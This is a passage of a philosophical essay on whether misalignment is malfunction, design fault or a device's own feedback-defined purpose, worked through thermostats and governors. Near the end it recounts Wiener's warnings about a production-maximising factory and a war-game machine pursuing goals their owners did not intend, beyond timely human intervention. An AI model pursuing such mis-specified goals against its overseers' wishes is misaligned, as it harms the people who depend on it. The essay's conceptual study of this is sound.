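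Under Baker's definition, the hallway thermostat does not malfunction, because it keeps the air around its sensor at 20°C, as its manufacturer intended. The heating system is a separate artifact with a different designer, who presumably intended it to keep the bedrooms comfortable. Read literally, the definition therefore implies that the heating system malfunctions every cold night.

A failure can belong to a thermostat even if the standard it fails to meet comes from outside it, which is useful to anyone who thinks that misalignment is malfunction. One might object that none of these failures is really in the device, since the laws of physics apply equally to a good thermostat and a bad one, and 23°C is a failure only because of what people want. Baker accepts that there would be no malfunctions in a world without beliefs, desires and intentions, but denies that this makes them less real.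 Debts and driving licences would not exist in such a world either, but they are real in ours.

### A prototype that has never worked

Suppose an inventor builds the first governor of a new kind, and it has hunted since its first run. Most people would say that it does not work, which implies that there is something it ought to be doing. A purely historical theory of function has difficulty accounting for this judgment. No earlier governor of this kind has steadied an engine, so no past success explains why this one exists. On such a theory, the governor therefore has no function, and its hunting does not count as a malfunction.

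Artiga divides the problem into two parts. The first example of a new kind of artifact can have a function, and an item can have a function that nothing of its kind has ever been able to perform. An early prototype of the zip fastener illustrates both. Its inventor, Gideon Sundback, might have thought that it was for joining two edges but did not work yet. A theory that derives functions from past selection cannot accommodate the first part and has difficulty with the second.

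The difficulty also arises with later machines. The maker of the overtuned governor may have sold hundreds of them, all of which hunt. The factory built the hundredth because customers trusted the catalogue, not because the first ninety-nine ran steadily.

A defender of the historical theory can answer that the overtuned governor belongs to a wider kind, the centrifugal governor, and that many thousands of these have steadied engines. This answer is plausible when a maker has altered one dimension of a familiar machine. It may even cover the compound governor that Maxwell studied, which combined Jenkin's arrangement with Thomson's. But it is less plausible the more original the machine is, and the first governor ever made had no predecessors.

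Millikan's own theory does not require an item to have successful ancestors. An item can also have a function if it was produced by something that has a proper function and normally performs it by producing such items. An inventor's intentions may be an example. If people can form intentions because acting on them tended to bring about the intended results, then a machine built to carry out an intention has the derived function of doing what the inventor wanted. On this account, the prototype governor has the function of steadying the engine, but the standard comes from the inventor's intention, and the relevant history is that of the human mind rather than of governors.

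An intention-based theory gives the same result in one step. The inventor built the prototype to keep an engine at a steady speed, so this is its function, and it has failed to perform it from the start. Baker's definition also gives this result, provided that some governor could keep the engine steady and the inventor knows how to operate the engine.

Intention-based theories have trouble with useful effects that nobody intended. Artiga's example is a totem pole that strengthens a group's sense of identity, although no member of the group intended this. The axle grease that may keep a Jenkin governor steady is a mechanical example. Suppose mechanics applied the grease to prevent wear, and workshops kept using a particular thick grease because governors treated with it ran well, though nobody knew why. Damping can then be a function of the grease under the historical theory, but not under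 a theory based only on intentions. This difference would affect the diagnosis if someone changed to a thinner grease and the governor began to hunt.

Artiga combines the two. In a paradigm case of artifact function, people have reproduced the artifact partly because it performs the function, and someone with control over it also intends it to do so. Either condition is probably enough for a marginal case. An ordinary thermostat satisfies both, the grease satisfies the first, and the prototype governor satisfies the second. Even if the prototype's function is marginal, it still sets a standard that the prototype can fail to meet.

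The view that misalignment is a kind of malfunction is easiest to defend, at least for new machines, if it defines malfunction by what the makers intended. This is a minor restriction in engineering, where somebody usually did intend something. But uncertainty about what the makers intended then makes it uncertain whether a device is malfunctioning.

### Whether a historical function can survive a defect

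The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies thinks that historical theories cannot explain malfunction, even when an item has a long line of successful ancestors. If he is right, historical theories lose the advantage that Millikan claimed they had over Cummins's theory.

Davies's argument concerns what qualifies an item for its category. On the historical theory, as he describes it, past tokens of a trait did F, the trait was heritable, and doing F helped organisms with the trait reproduce more than those without it, which is why tokens of the trait exist today. Davies insists that "the trait" must refer to the same thing throughout. When soot blackened the tree trunks near Manchester, dark wings hid peppered moths from birds, so selection favoured dark wings, not wing colour in general. Likewise, it favoured hearts that could pump.

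If the category contains only items with the successful property, a heart that cannot pump is outside it, so the heart has no function of pumping and does not malfunction. Davies suggests that historical theorists could instead include unsuccessful items from the beginning, but then they attribute success to items that never had any, and their account of the history is wrong. Much the same argument applies to thermostats. The factory stayed open because of the success of thermostats that could switch a heater off. The stuck thermostat cannot do this, so it would belong only to a broader class, that of wall-mounted boxes.

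Ema Sullivan-Bissett has given two replies. The first is that the argument, even if it succeeds, covers only items that were defective from the start. A heart that once pumped had the successful property, so it entered the category. Davies assumes without argument that it leaves the category when it loses the property, but historical theorists have always denied this.

This reply also applies to manufactured devices. The stuck thermostat used to switch, the drifted thermostat used to read correctly, and the worn governor's damper used to hold its oil. All three devices worked when they entered their categories, so they can malfunction now.

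The second reply deals with congenital defects. Sullivan-Bissett defines a category that is wider than the successful items but narrower than everything of roughly the same sort. An item belongs to it if it has one of a set of structural properties and stands in the right causal and historical relation to an earlier item that had one of those properties, had what enabled it to do F, and was selected for doing F. The set includes structures that do not work. In biology, one might define the set as the structures produced by genetic development close enough to that of successful ancestors to count as a reasonable attempt at the same organ. The category would then exclude a shapeless lump of tissue in the chest but include the hearts of people with Holt-Oram syndrome, which have structural defects caused by mutations in a single gene but are still recognisably hearts.

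The manufactured equivalent of a congenital defect is a thermostat that left the factory with its contacts already fused. We can explain why it is a reasonable attempt at a thermostat at least as easily as in the biological case. It came off the same production line as the working ones, from the same drawing, and an inspector could list the few ways it differs from them. The drawing arguably brings the designer's intentions back in, so a theorist who wished to avoid intentions could appeal to the history of the production line instead.

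Maarten Franssen gives Davies another answer, which may suit factory production even better. Selection for a trait requires only that past tokens contributed on average, not that every one did. Similarly, a manufacturer will keep making a model if most of the units work. The defective units made in the past still belonged to the successful type, and so do those made today.

This reply does not solve the problem of prototypes. Sullivan-Bissett states that the first item of a new kind may have the right structure but lacks the required ancestors, so it has no function and cannot malfunction. This may be acceptable for biological traits, because it is doubtful whether a new mutation is for anything, but it is not acceptable for governors, because engineers routinely judge prototypes to be failures. Whether the theory counts the overtuned governor as malfunctioning again depends on how broadly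 one defines its kind. The reply therefore allows the historical theory to explain malfunction in defective copies of a working design, but not in designs that have never worked.

### The debate in 2025

*Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) reports that philosophers still disagree about what functions are, and have produced so many accounts of malfunction that even a general overview is difficult. Some of the disagreements are about whether a malfunctioning thermostat is still a thermostat. On one interpretation it is a defective thermostat, while on the other it is not a thermostat at all, just as a forged banknote is not money. The second interpretation is close to Davies's conclusion.

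The same difficulty has appeared in applied ontology, where researchers devise general categories for organising information in databases. In Basic Formal Ontology, a widely used scheme with an international standard, a function is a kind of disposition. An item has this disposition because of its physical makeup, which evolution or design produced. A physical change that destroys the disposition therefore destroys the function. Toyoshima and Jansen give the example of a car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel. The car no longer has the disposition to start, so the scheme implies that starting is no longer one of its functions and that the car is not malfunctioning.

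They also recount a distinction from Jansen's earlier work. An object *has a malfunction* if it has a function but lacks the disposition to perform it. It *is malfunctioning* if it fails to perform its function when the situation calls for it. In July, with the heating off, the drifted thermostat has a malfunction but is not malfunctioning. Baker's definition identifies only the second condition, because it requires an operator who is trying to use the object. A governor that would hunt if it lost its whole load could have a malfunction for years before anyone saw it malfunctioning.

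Their own proposal combines the intentions of makers and users. Informally, an artifact malfunctions when someone intends to use it for the purpose it was made for and it fails to perform that function as intended. They give a separate account of natural objects that people use, such as a pebble that fails to hold down a sheet of paper in a strong wind.

The informal version fits the stuck thermostat well, but the formal version fits it less clearly. It requires the artifact to still have its function while failing to realise it, and Toyoshima and Jansen assume that functions rest on dispositions. They describe a clay pot that fails to contain liquid because the structure underlying its disposition is damaged. If the damage is bad enough, the pot seems to lose the disposition, and therefore the function, so it would not be malfunctioning by their definition. A fused switch seems to raise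 the same problem.

They suggest that repairability might be a disposition to regain what the artifact has lost, and leave the details for later. This could help with the fused switch, but not obviously with the prototype governor, which never had the disposition to steady an engine and so has nothing to regain.

Philosophers also disagree about amulets. In a recent theory, M. A. Roberts, contrary to Baker, treats an artifact's inability ever to perform its function as a severe case of malfunction. Toyoshima and Jansen suggest that an amulet may not have the function of driving away evil spirits, only a "placebo capacity" to satisfy its owner's wish for protection. A prototype governor that hunts is a more ordinary failure than an amulet, because other governors do steady engines. But the disagreement shows that philosophers have not settled how far an intention alone can give an artifact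 a function.

### What the view must say about the hallway

If misalignment is malfunction, something in the hallway case must be failing to do what it is for. The wall unit is a poor candidate, because it would control the heating of a single room well.

The historical theory explains why the thermostat's success in the hallway does not help the family. Past thermostats were kept in use because they usually hung where the air was about as warm as in the rooms people used. Millikan calls the circumstances that explain such past successes Normal conditions. An item can fail outside them without being defective, as most sperm do when they never fertilise an egg. The hallway thermostat is arguably also a sound device outside its Normal conditions. Clause (b) of Baker's definition gives a similar result if the manufacturer designed the unit for rooms that are representative of the house.

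On this view, it must therefore be the heating system that malfunctions. The system's designer chose where to put the sensor, so the hallway is not an unexpected condition for the system, though it may be for the wall unit. Baker's discussion leaves some doubt about whether even the system malfunctions. She distinguishes a design whose mechanism does not operate as expected from one whose mechanism operates as planned but does not achieve the intended function. The hallway system belongs in the second group, along with her examples, the amulet and the perpetual-motion machine.

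But Baker's reason for denying that those two malfunction is that nothing could perform their functions, whereas plenty of heating systems keep bedrooms at 20°C. The hallway system cannot do so at any fixed setting. With the dial at nearly 27°C, the bedrooms reach 20°C when it is freezing outdoors but 22.5°C when it is 10°C outdoors. On the broad reading of physical possibility, which Baker's other examples require, this failure is a malfunction due to defective design.

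A defender of this view can accept the verdict, but it stretches the ordinary use of "malfunction", since a technician who tested every component would find nothing to replace. The verdict also depends on saying that the system's function is to warm the bedrooms rather than to keep its sensor at 20°C, and on whose description of the function counts.

The view must also treat the system's steering as incidental. Suppose the family puts an electric heater in the coldest bedroom. Some of its warmth reaches the hallway, so the thermostat runs the main heater less and the other bedrooms get colder. The stuck thermostat would not react. On this view, the two systems differ only in how they fail, and the difference matters mainly to whoever has to fix them.

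## The view that the fault lies in the design

Since a technician would find nothing to replace in the hallway system, many engineers would conclude that the fault is in the plan, not the equipment. On this view, the thermostat has no aim that differs from its designer's. The designer wanted warm bedrooms but planned a system that controls the hallway, and the system works as planned. The device's apparent goal is the result of the designer's mistake, so there is no need to ascribe a goal to the device.

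*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives this idea a standard form. It defines a system's function as what people intend the system to do, and a functional specification as the description of that function. A system can fail by departing from its specification, or while complying with a specification that describes the function inadequately. The paper calls this inadequacy a specification fault. People may notice such a fault only through its consequences, so the paper accepts that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

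*Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, describes an incident that exposed such a fault. A water supply used for firefighting had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could switch to another supply if the first failed. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The designers wanted the alarm to detect a loss of water, but it could detect only low pressure. Like the hallway thermostat, it measured the wrong quantity, but nobody would say it had a goal of its own.

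Specification and design mistakes are common in control systems. Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents for its booklet *Out of control* (2003). According to FMLink's trade report *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44 per cent of them, design and implementation in 15 per cent, and operation and maintenance in another 15 per cent. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but it gives engineers some reason to check the design as well as the components.

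### The stage at which each device went wrong

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) divide the making of an artefact into stages, using a screwdriver as their example. The specification gives the tool's purpose, which is to turn screws. The function definition identifies rotation as an action that will achieve this. The design is for a tool that can perform the action, with a tip that fits the head of the screw. Physical implementation involves choosing the materials and building the tool.

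Something can go wrong at every stage. A specification may be unattainable. A toolmaker who tried to turn screws by hitting them would have chosen the wrong function, and one who drew a screwdriver tip of the wrong shape would have made a design error. A glass screwdriver would be a failure of physical implementation.

They do not discuss thermostats or governors, but the stages apply fairly easily to both. The specification of the heating system is to keep the bedrooms at 20°C. Its function definition is to turn the heater on and off as the bedroom air cools and warms. The design includes the position of the sensor, and the physical implementation is the equipment in the house.

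| Device | Stage | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck thermostat | Physical implementation | The switch contacts fused |
| Drifted thermostat | Physical implementation | The sensor came to read 3°C low |
| Hallway thermostat | Specification, function definition or design | The system controls the air in the wrong place |
| Worn governor | Physical implementation | Oil slips past the damper's plunger |
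| Overtuned governor | Design | The drawing calls for too strong a response |

The hallway thermostat's fault could lie at any of three stages, depending on what the designer was thinking. If the designer wanted to warm the bedrooms but chose to control the hallway air, assuming it would be equally warm, the function definition is wrong. If the designer meant to control the bedroom air but marked the sensor on the wrong wall, the error is in the design. If the written requirement was only "20°C at the thermostat", the specification is at fault and everything after it is correct. The bedrooms are at 15°C in all three cases, so the temperature alone is not enough to identify the designer's mistake.

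Industrial standards make a similar distinction between faults in the design and faults in the parts. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, covers failures with a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can remove. The counterpart is a random hardware failure. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes the definition of this as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware.

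The overtuned governor and the hallway system fail systematically, while the worn governor and the stuck thermostat have random hardware failures. The drifted thermostat's failure is random if one sensor has aged and systematic if the factory miscalibrated a whole batch, although in the second case the drawing was right and each thermostat still steers to 23°C.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of malfunction. A particular artefact *dysfunctions* if and only if it is less reliable or less effective at performing its function than one justifiably expects of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it usually starts the car but sometimes does not. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it always leaves streaks.

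Whether an artefact dysfunctions depends on its capacity, so a sound anti-aircraft missile may miss its target without dysfunctioning. The standard also depends on the type of artefact. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if it hits as often as other guns of the same model.

The stuck thermostat, the drifted thermostat and the worn governor are all dysfunctional by this definition. The drifted thermostat is ineffective rather than unreliable, because it is wrong by the same 3°C every night.

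An artefact *misfunctions* when it can do its job but also does some avoidable harm. Olympus recalled certain film cameras because a defect in the flash circuit could make them overheat. They took perfectly good pictures, but they might burn the photographer. The definition for a particular artefact has three conditions:

- using it produces a certain side effect;
- the side effect gives someone a reason not to use it; and
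- normal artefacts of the same type do not produce that side effect.

A whole type can misfunction too. A manufacturer sold a gas range without an adequate heat shield under the oven, and the heat scorched kitchen floors. The oven cooked food properly, and the range had no shield that could have failed. A type misfunctions if using its tokens typically produces a side effect like this, the side effect gives people a reason not to use them, and a comparable type with the same function could in principle avoid it.

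When only one token misfunctions, it is usually because a component has a hidden dysfunction, such as a worn seal that lets carbon monoxide out of a water heater. A whole type misfunctions because it is poorly designed, and the manufacturer then has to recall the product because repairing one token would not fix the others.

Floridi and colleagues prefer to say that a camera's function is to take pictures, and that not burning the user is a constraint on how it should do so. One might object that the function is to take pictures without burning anyone, in which case an overheating camera dysfunctions. They reply that such a function would also have to exclude an endless list of other things, such as smoke, bad smells, distracting noises and interference with other appliances. The distinction between function and constraint seems right for cameras, where the picture and the burn are easy to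 tell apart, but it is harder to apply to a regulator, whose function is itself to keep something within limits.

### Franssen's reasons for not using a thing

The condition about reasons comes from Maarten Franssen's *The normativity of artefacts*. According to Franssen, to call something a malfunctioning drill is to say that its features give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. The same formula applies to any kind of artefact, but only to its proper use, since a burnt-out iron may still work well as a paperweight.

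The reason must come from the artefact's own features. Franssen holds that every artefact has a use plan, which sets out how to operate it, in what circumstances, and what abilities the user needs. A clinical thermometer is useless for checking an oven, but it is not malfunctioning. Likewise, the wall unit in the hallway is not malfunctioning if its instructions specify installation in a room typical of the house.

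Whether something is malfunctioning can also depend on what the user knows. In Franssen's example, a computer with a virus is malfunctioning for someone who can only run the installed programs, but works as reliably as ever for someone who can remove the virus. Similarly, a householder who knows how to correct for the drifted thermostat's error has no complaint. On this account, there may be no single answer to whether the thermostat is malfunctioning.

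Floridi and colleagues like the definition's flexibility in covering both dysfunction and misfunction, but they find it insufficient. Pollution is a reason not to drive a petrol car, yet people do not say that every petrol car is malfunctioning. Requiring the reason to be decisive would count the scorched floor and exclude the pollution, but it would also exclude too much. A car that squeals horribly is malfunctioning, even though its owner may sensibly go on driving it.

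They solve this by asking whether the harm is avoidable. Other cars run without squealing and other ovens don't damage the floor, whereas burning petrol inevitably pollutes. For a harm to count as avoidable, an alternative must be available without extraordinary effort and be about as useful. They expect that as clean vehicles spread, people may come to regard pollution as a misfunction, so a car could begin to misfunction without itself changing.

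Avoidability is also a sensible test of malfunction in thermostats. A sound thermostat lets the room temperature swing by a degree, which gives a householder who wants a steadier temperature a slight reason not to use it. But an on-off switch needs some gap between the temperatures at which it turns on and off, so the swing is unavoidable and, like the exhaust of an ordinary petrol car, is not a malfunction.

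### When every governor of a model hunts

The overtuned governor is a hard case for this scheme. Every governor of its type hunts, so this one is no less effective than expected and does not dysfunction.

A hunting governor does not seem to misfunction either. The overheating camera still takes pictures, but a governor whose job is to keep the speed nearly uniform is failing at that job when it hunts, so the hunting is not a side effect of doing the job. One could still classify the hunting as misfunction by giving the governor a more modest function, such as preventing the engine from running away. The governor might do that adequately while hunting, and the hunting would then be an avoidable harm, like the scorched floor. But few buyers would accept that this was all the governor was for.

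Floridi and colleagues consider a badly designed ball-pen that writes poorly on most kinds of paper. They say that pens of this type do not dysfunction, because the pens "behave as well as one can expect for that type, namely, badly". They are also reluctant to say that the pens function properly, since the pens cannot achieve their goal. Similarly, the overtuned governor is not dysfunctioning, probably not misfunctioning, and not functioning properly either.

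They add that an atypical device of a badly designed type may work well by luck. Suppose a workshop fills one overtuned governor with oil much thicker than the drawing specifies, which raises the damping by 40 per cent. By Maxwell's condition, it will run steadily. The only governor that works is then the one that departs from the drawing, which is a problem for anyone who equates good condition with matching the drawing.

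A whole model can still be called dysfunctional, because a type can itself be a token of a more general type. If every camera of one Olympus model failed to take pictures, Floridi and colleagues would blame the design of the model, but they allow that one could also call the model dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. Likewise, the overtuned model performs poorly compared with other centrifugal governors. Whether a governor dysfunctions then depends on what it is compared with. A buyer comparing governors from several makers can say that this one dysfunctions, while a foreman comparing it with others from the same workshop can say that it does not.

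Much also depends on what one may "justifiably" expect, which Floridi and colleagues leave for later analysis. If the maker's catalogue promises a steady speed, a buyer seems justified in expecting it. Since every governor of the model falls short, they would all dysfunction, contrary to what the ball-pen example suggests.

Franssen's definition gives a simpler answer, that each governor malfunctions because its features give an engine owner a reason not to rely on it. Yet Franssen doubts that a whole type can malfunction in the sense of being unable to do its job at all, because it is hard to see how anyone could market a product if no copy worked. Prototypes can fail in this way. Many early jet engines exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition, but Franssen still counts them as jet engines because of their design. The doubt has less force for a governor that steadies some engines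 and hunts on others, since such a governor could well be sold.

The hallway system raises a further problem if the designer planned it for only one house. It is then the only token of its type, so it cannot perform worse than other tokens of that type. It can count as dysfunctional only in comparison with heating systems in general.

Avižienis and colleagues can describe these cases more easily because they do not compare a device with others of its kind. They call a fault dormant until it causes an error in the state of the system, and active once it does. A governor that runs well for years and hunts only after a drive belt snaps has had a dormant development fault since it was designed. They can say this without deciding whether the governor was functioning properly in the meantime.

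### A thermostat run by a program

In many thermostats, a program now controls when the heater turns on and off. Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot dysfunction. If they are right, a wrong control rule in such a thermostat is always somebody's mistake rather than a failure of the program.

Software has an extra stage of production, because someone has to devise an algorithm and then write it in a programming language. The type is the compiled program, and each installed copy is a token. All copies contain the same instructions, so on sound hardware no copy can be less reliable or effective than another, and none can dysfunction. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but mistakenly writes a program that adds them, every copy will add correctly. On this view, one should strictly judge it as a program for adding.

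A single copy cannot misfunction either. In 2008 an update to the game *EVE Online* used the same file name, boot.ini, as a file the operating system needed to start, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update contained the mistake, so there were no normal copies to compare with the harmful ones.

A software type can misfunction only by comparison with another program that meets the same general requirements. For example, a word processor that restarts when someone indents a line misfunctions compared with a rival that does not. Floridi and colleagues doubt that even this is a genuine misfunction, since one can always trace it to the design or the specification. They conclude that Millikan was wrong to think that members of every functional category can be defective.

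Some apparent exceptions are faults in something else. If a scratched disc corrupts an instruction, proponents of this view lean towards blaming the hardware. If the compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine instructions, introduces an error, the fault is in the compiler's own design.

A thermostat with a working sensor could have a program that mistakenly subtracts 3°C from every reading. It would behave just like the drifted thermostat next door, and turning down the dial would help both households equally. According to the scheme, the drifted thermostat dysfunctions, while the program does exactly what its programmer wrote. This difference doesn't affect the temperature of either room, but it matters to the manufacturer, who must replace one sensor in the first case and correct every copy of the program in the second.

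The argument about the adding program may also apply too widely. It removes the failure by changing the standard to fit the product, and one could do the same for the overtuned governor by calling it a device for making engines surge. Software is special because its copies do not vary or wear. That is a good reason to deny that one copy is worse than the rest, but not to deny that all of them fail to do what the programmer wanted.

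The Nest thermostat is a practical test of the claim. *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (The Register, 2016) describes a December firmware update that left thermostats unresponsive, often with drained batteries and unable to control the heating. Matt Rogers, a co-founder of Nest, said the update had introduced a bug that took about two weeks to appear. Yet Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, describes a customer who woke to a cold house as one of a select few affected.

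Floridi and colleagues can explain why only some homes went cold even if all the copies of the program were alike. They can say that identical instructions may have different results when the batteries, wiring or settings differ, and that a fair comparison would hold these fixed. This answer defends their claim about software. But the customer bought the whole device, and a thermostat that goes dead while others of the same model keep working is less reliable than one would expect. A thermostat can therefore dysfunction because of its program, even if the program itself cannot.

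Faults in memory make it even harder to separate the program from the device. Morgan finds the standard definition of random hardware failure incomplete, and gives the example of stray photons that alter a bit in memory. Suppose a thermostat stores its set point of 20°C in binary, as 10100. If one bit changes and the number becomes 10110, the thermostat will hold the room at 22°C in any weather. The drawing and the program are correct, and no part has worn out, but Floridi and colleagues would presumably attribute the failure to the hardware.

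The philosopher Joe Dewhurst takes the argument further in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020). Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013) had classified the ways in which computing systems go wrong, of which malfunction in the philosophers' usual sense was only one. Dewhurst argues that none of them is an error in the computing itself. He attributes mistakes in design, manufacture, programming and use to the people responsible. The remaining cases are physical breakdowns, which either stop the machine from computing or change the rule it follows.

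Dewhurst's example is an AND gate, a component that should give an output only when both inputs are on. If its sensitivity changes, it may respond when either input is on, which makes it an OR gate. Dewhurst accepts that the component may be malfunctioning, but denies that it is computing wrongly, because it follows the rule now built into its physical structure and has no access to the rule its designer had in mind. By the same reasoning, the thermostat with the altered bit correctly follows the rule of holding the room at 22°C.

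One can resist this view by giving a device two functions. Dewhurst reports a proposal by Tucker that separates a mechanism's proper function, which selection or a designer's intentions determine, from its actual function, which depends only on its physical structure. A miscomputation is then a mismatch between the two functions. Dewhurst grants that such mismatches explain what people usually mean by "miscomputation". The thermostat's proper function would be to hold 20°C and its actual function to hold 22°C, a mismatch that comes close to the working definition of misalignment.

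### What the finished device is doing

Calling something a design fault identifies who erred and at what stage, but it does not describe what the finished device is doing. The firefighting alarm and the hallway thermostat have much the same fault, since both measure the wrong quantity. The alarm stays silent, while the thermostat keeps adjusting the heater to hold the hallway at 20°C. The overtuned governor also has a design fault but, unlike the thermostat, doesn't hold anything steady.

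Faults with different origins can also produce the same behavior. The drifted thermostat has a failed part and the misprogrammed one does not, yet both hold the room at 23°C despite changes in the weather. Sorting devices by the origin of the fault therefore separates some that behave alike and groups together others that behave quite differently.

This matters to anyone who wants to predict what a device will do. Suppose someone leaves the front door open on a freezing evening and the hallway cools. The heater will run for longer, and the bedrooms will get warmer if the draught does not reach them. If the heater runs continuously, the bedrooms will climb from 15°C towards 22.5°C. To predict this, one needs to know that the system regulates the hallway air; knowing that the designer made a mistake does not help. A stranger could discover what the system regulates by experimenting in an abandoned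 house, without knowing what the designer wanted.

A defender of the engineering answer can accept all this. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's function from its behaviour, which is the sequence of states it passes through, and from the structure that produces the behaviour. An engineer can therefore describe the case without mentioning a goal of the device, by saying that the function was to heat the bedrooms, the behaviour is to keep the hallway at 20°C, and the fault is in the position of the sensor.

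The reply is good, but it relies on more than the location of the fault. A record of the hallway's temperature on calm evenings would not distinguish a thermostat from a heater on a well-chosen timer. The claim that the system regulates the hallway is also a claim about what it would do if the door opened or the weather changed. Engineers can treat this as a fact about cause and effect. The founders of cybernetics thought such a fact was enough to give a machine a purpose.

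## The view that a feedback device has a purpose of its own

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper that founded this view to the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict an aircraft's future position. Gunners had to aim at this position because a shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach the aircraft's altitude, according to Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*.

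In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that some machines have purposes in themselves, and not only in the minds of the people who build and use them. They do not discuss machines whose purposes conflict with their designers', but they treat the two kinds of purpose as separate, which allows for such a conflict.

### A classification of behaviour

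In their method, an observer records how outside events modify an object and how the object changes its surroundings, but ignores its internal structure. They define behaviour as any change of the object with respect to its surroundings, and classify it in four steps.

1. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself is the source of the energy for its output. It is *passive* if the energy comes directly from outside, as when someone throws a stone, or if the object only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does.
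2. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. All other active behaviour is purposeless, or random.
3. Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve *feedback*, by which they mean negative feedback. With feedback, the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. A frog that strikes at a fly acts without feedback, because the strike is too quick for the sight of the fly to correct it.
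4. Feedback behaviour may be *predictive*. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever it is reacting to.

Most machines have no purpose of their own. Designers deliberately make a roulette wheel purposeless. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its orderly movement doesn't lead towards any final condition. A gun may also serve a definite purpose, but hitting a target is not intrinsic to how it works, since someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it changes course when its target does, without anyone having to aim it again. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines intrinsically purposeful.

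Whether an object has a purpose depends on which object the observer picks out. Ktesibios's water clock as a whole has no final condition, but the float inside it keeps the water at one level, so the float could have a purpose even though the clock has none.

The paper is less clear about machines without feedback. It describes a machine that cannot sense light but has been set to hit a luminous object, and it classes this behaviour as purposeful. Such a machine is hard to distinguish from a well-aimed gun. The paper also proposes that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. For the aimed machine, those signals presumably reached the person who aimed it.

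The final, firmer definition makes "teleological behaviour", which traditionally meant behaviour explained by its end, another name for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Teleology had a bad reputation because it seemed to place a cause after its effect. Feedback removes this difficulty because the signals reaching the torpedo now move its rudder now. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control, describes this as present causes with present effects, arranged in a circle.

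### Missing a goal and having the wrong one

A machine can have feedback and still fail. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine one that steers towards a moving light. If it overshoots badly, the light stimulates it even more strongly to turn the other way, so it overshoots again, and the swings grow until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to the mouth. The patient still wants to drink, but the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills.

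They explain that poorly damped feedback becomes positive at certain frequencies, so that it adds to an error instead of reducing it. In Maxwell's equations for Jenkin's governor, the correction arrives half a cycle late at one frequency and so reinforces the swing. In the sound governor with Y = 1, a swing at that frequency returns round the loop at 50 per cent of its original size and dies away. It returns at 133 per cent in the worn governor and 150 per cent in the overtuned one. All three governors still oppose slow departures from the same target speed, so it is reasonable to say that the worn and overtuned governors, which hunt, have the intended goal but miss it.

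This suggests an account of misalignment, although the 1943 paper does not state it. Suppose that the goal of a device with a working feedback loop is whatever state the loop restores. That state depends on how someone built and installed the device, including where the sensor is and at what reading the correction stops. The designer's wishes affect it only by affecting the construction. The loop can therefore restore a state other than the one the designer wanted, in which case the device is misaligned because it reaches its own goal but not the designer's. This account does not require the device to represent either goal.

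| Device | Its goal on this account | Does it reach that goal? | Is it the intended goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck thermostat | None, because the loop is open | – | – |
| Drifted thermostat | The room at 23°C | Yes | No, the value is wrong |
| Hallway thermostat | The hallway at 20°C | Yes | No, the variable is wrong |
| Worn governor | The intended speed | No | Yes |
| Overtuned governor | The intended speed | No | Yes |

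Engineers who classify faults by origin group the drifted thermostat with the stuck one. The cybernetic account groups it with the hallway thermostat, because both have a working feedback loop that reaches an unintended goal.

### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener (1960) came closer to describing misalignment in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article adapted from a lecture he gave in December 1959. He describes a bottle factory whose program maximises production. The factory might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that it should have stopped six months earlier. He also describes a machine that learns to conduct a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival.

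Norbert Wiener compares feedback machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

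The hallway thermostat is a mild example of the same mistake. Wiener attributes such failures to incomplete communication between people and machines, which is close to the view that the fault lies in the design. The two views can agree about who made the mistake, but the cybernetic view adds that the machine then has a purpose, which it continues to pursue after the designer is no longer involved.

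The bottle factory is more dangerous than the thermostat partly because it has no set point. The hallway system turns the heater off at 20.5°C, but no number of bottles would make a factory that maximises production stop.

Wiener was mainly worried about speed. He pointed out that people also act by feedback, so being able to stop a machine helps them little unless they have the information to know when. He compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals from them about his body's position. A householder is better off, because the bedrooms are noticeably cold on the first night and no serious harm occurs before morning. Learning makes the problem harder. Checkers programs of the time could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and Wiener thought that such techniques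 left designers without an effective understanding of what their machines were doing.

### Taylor's objections

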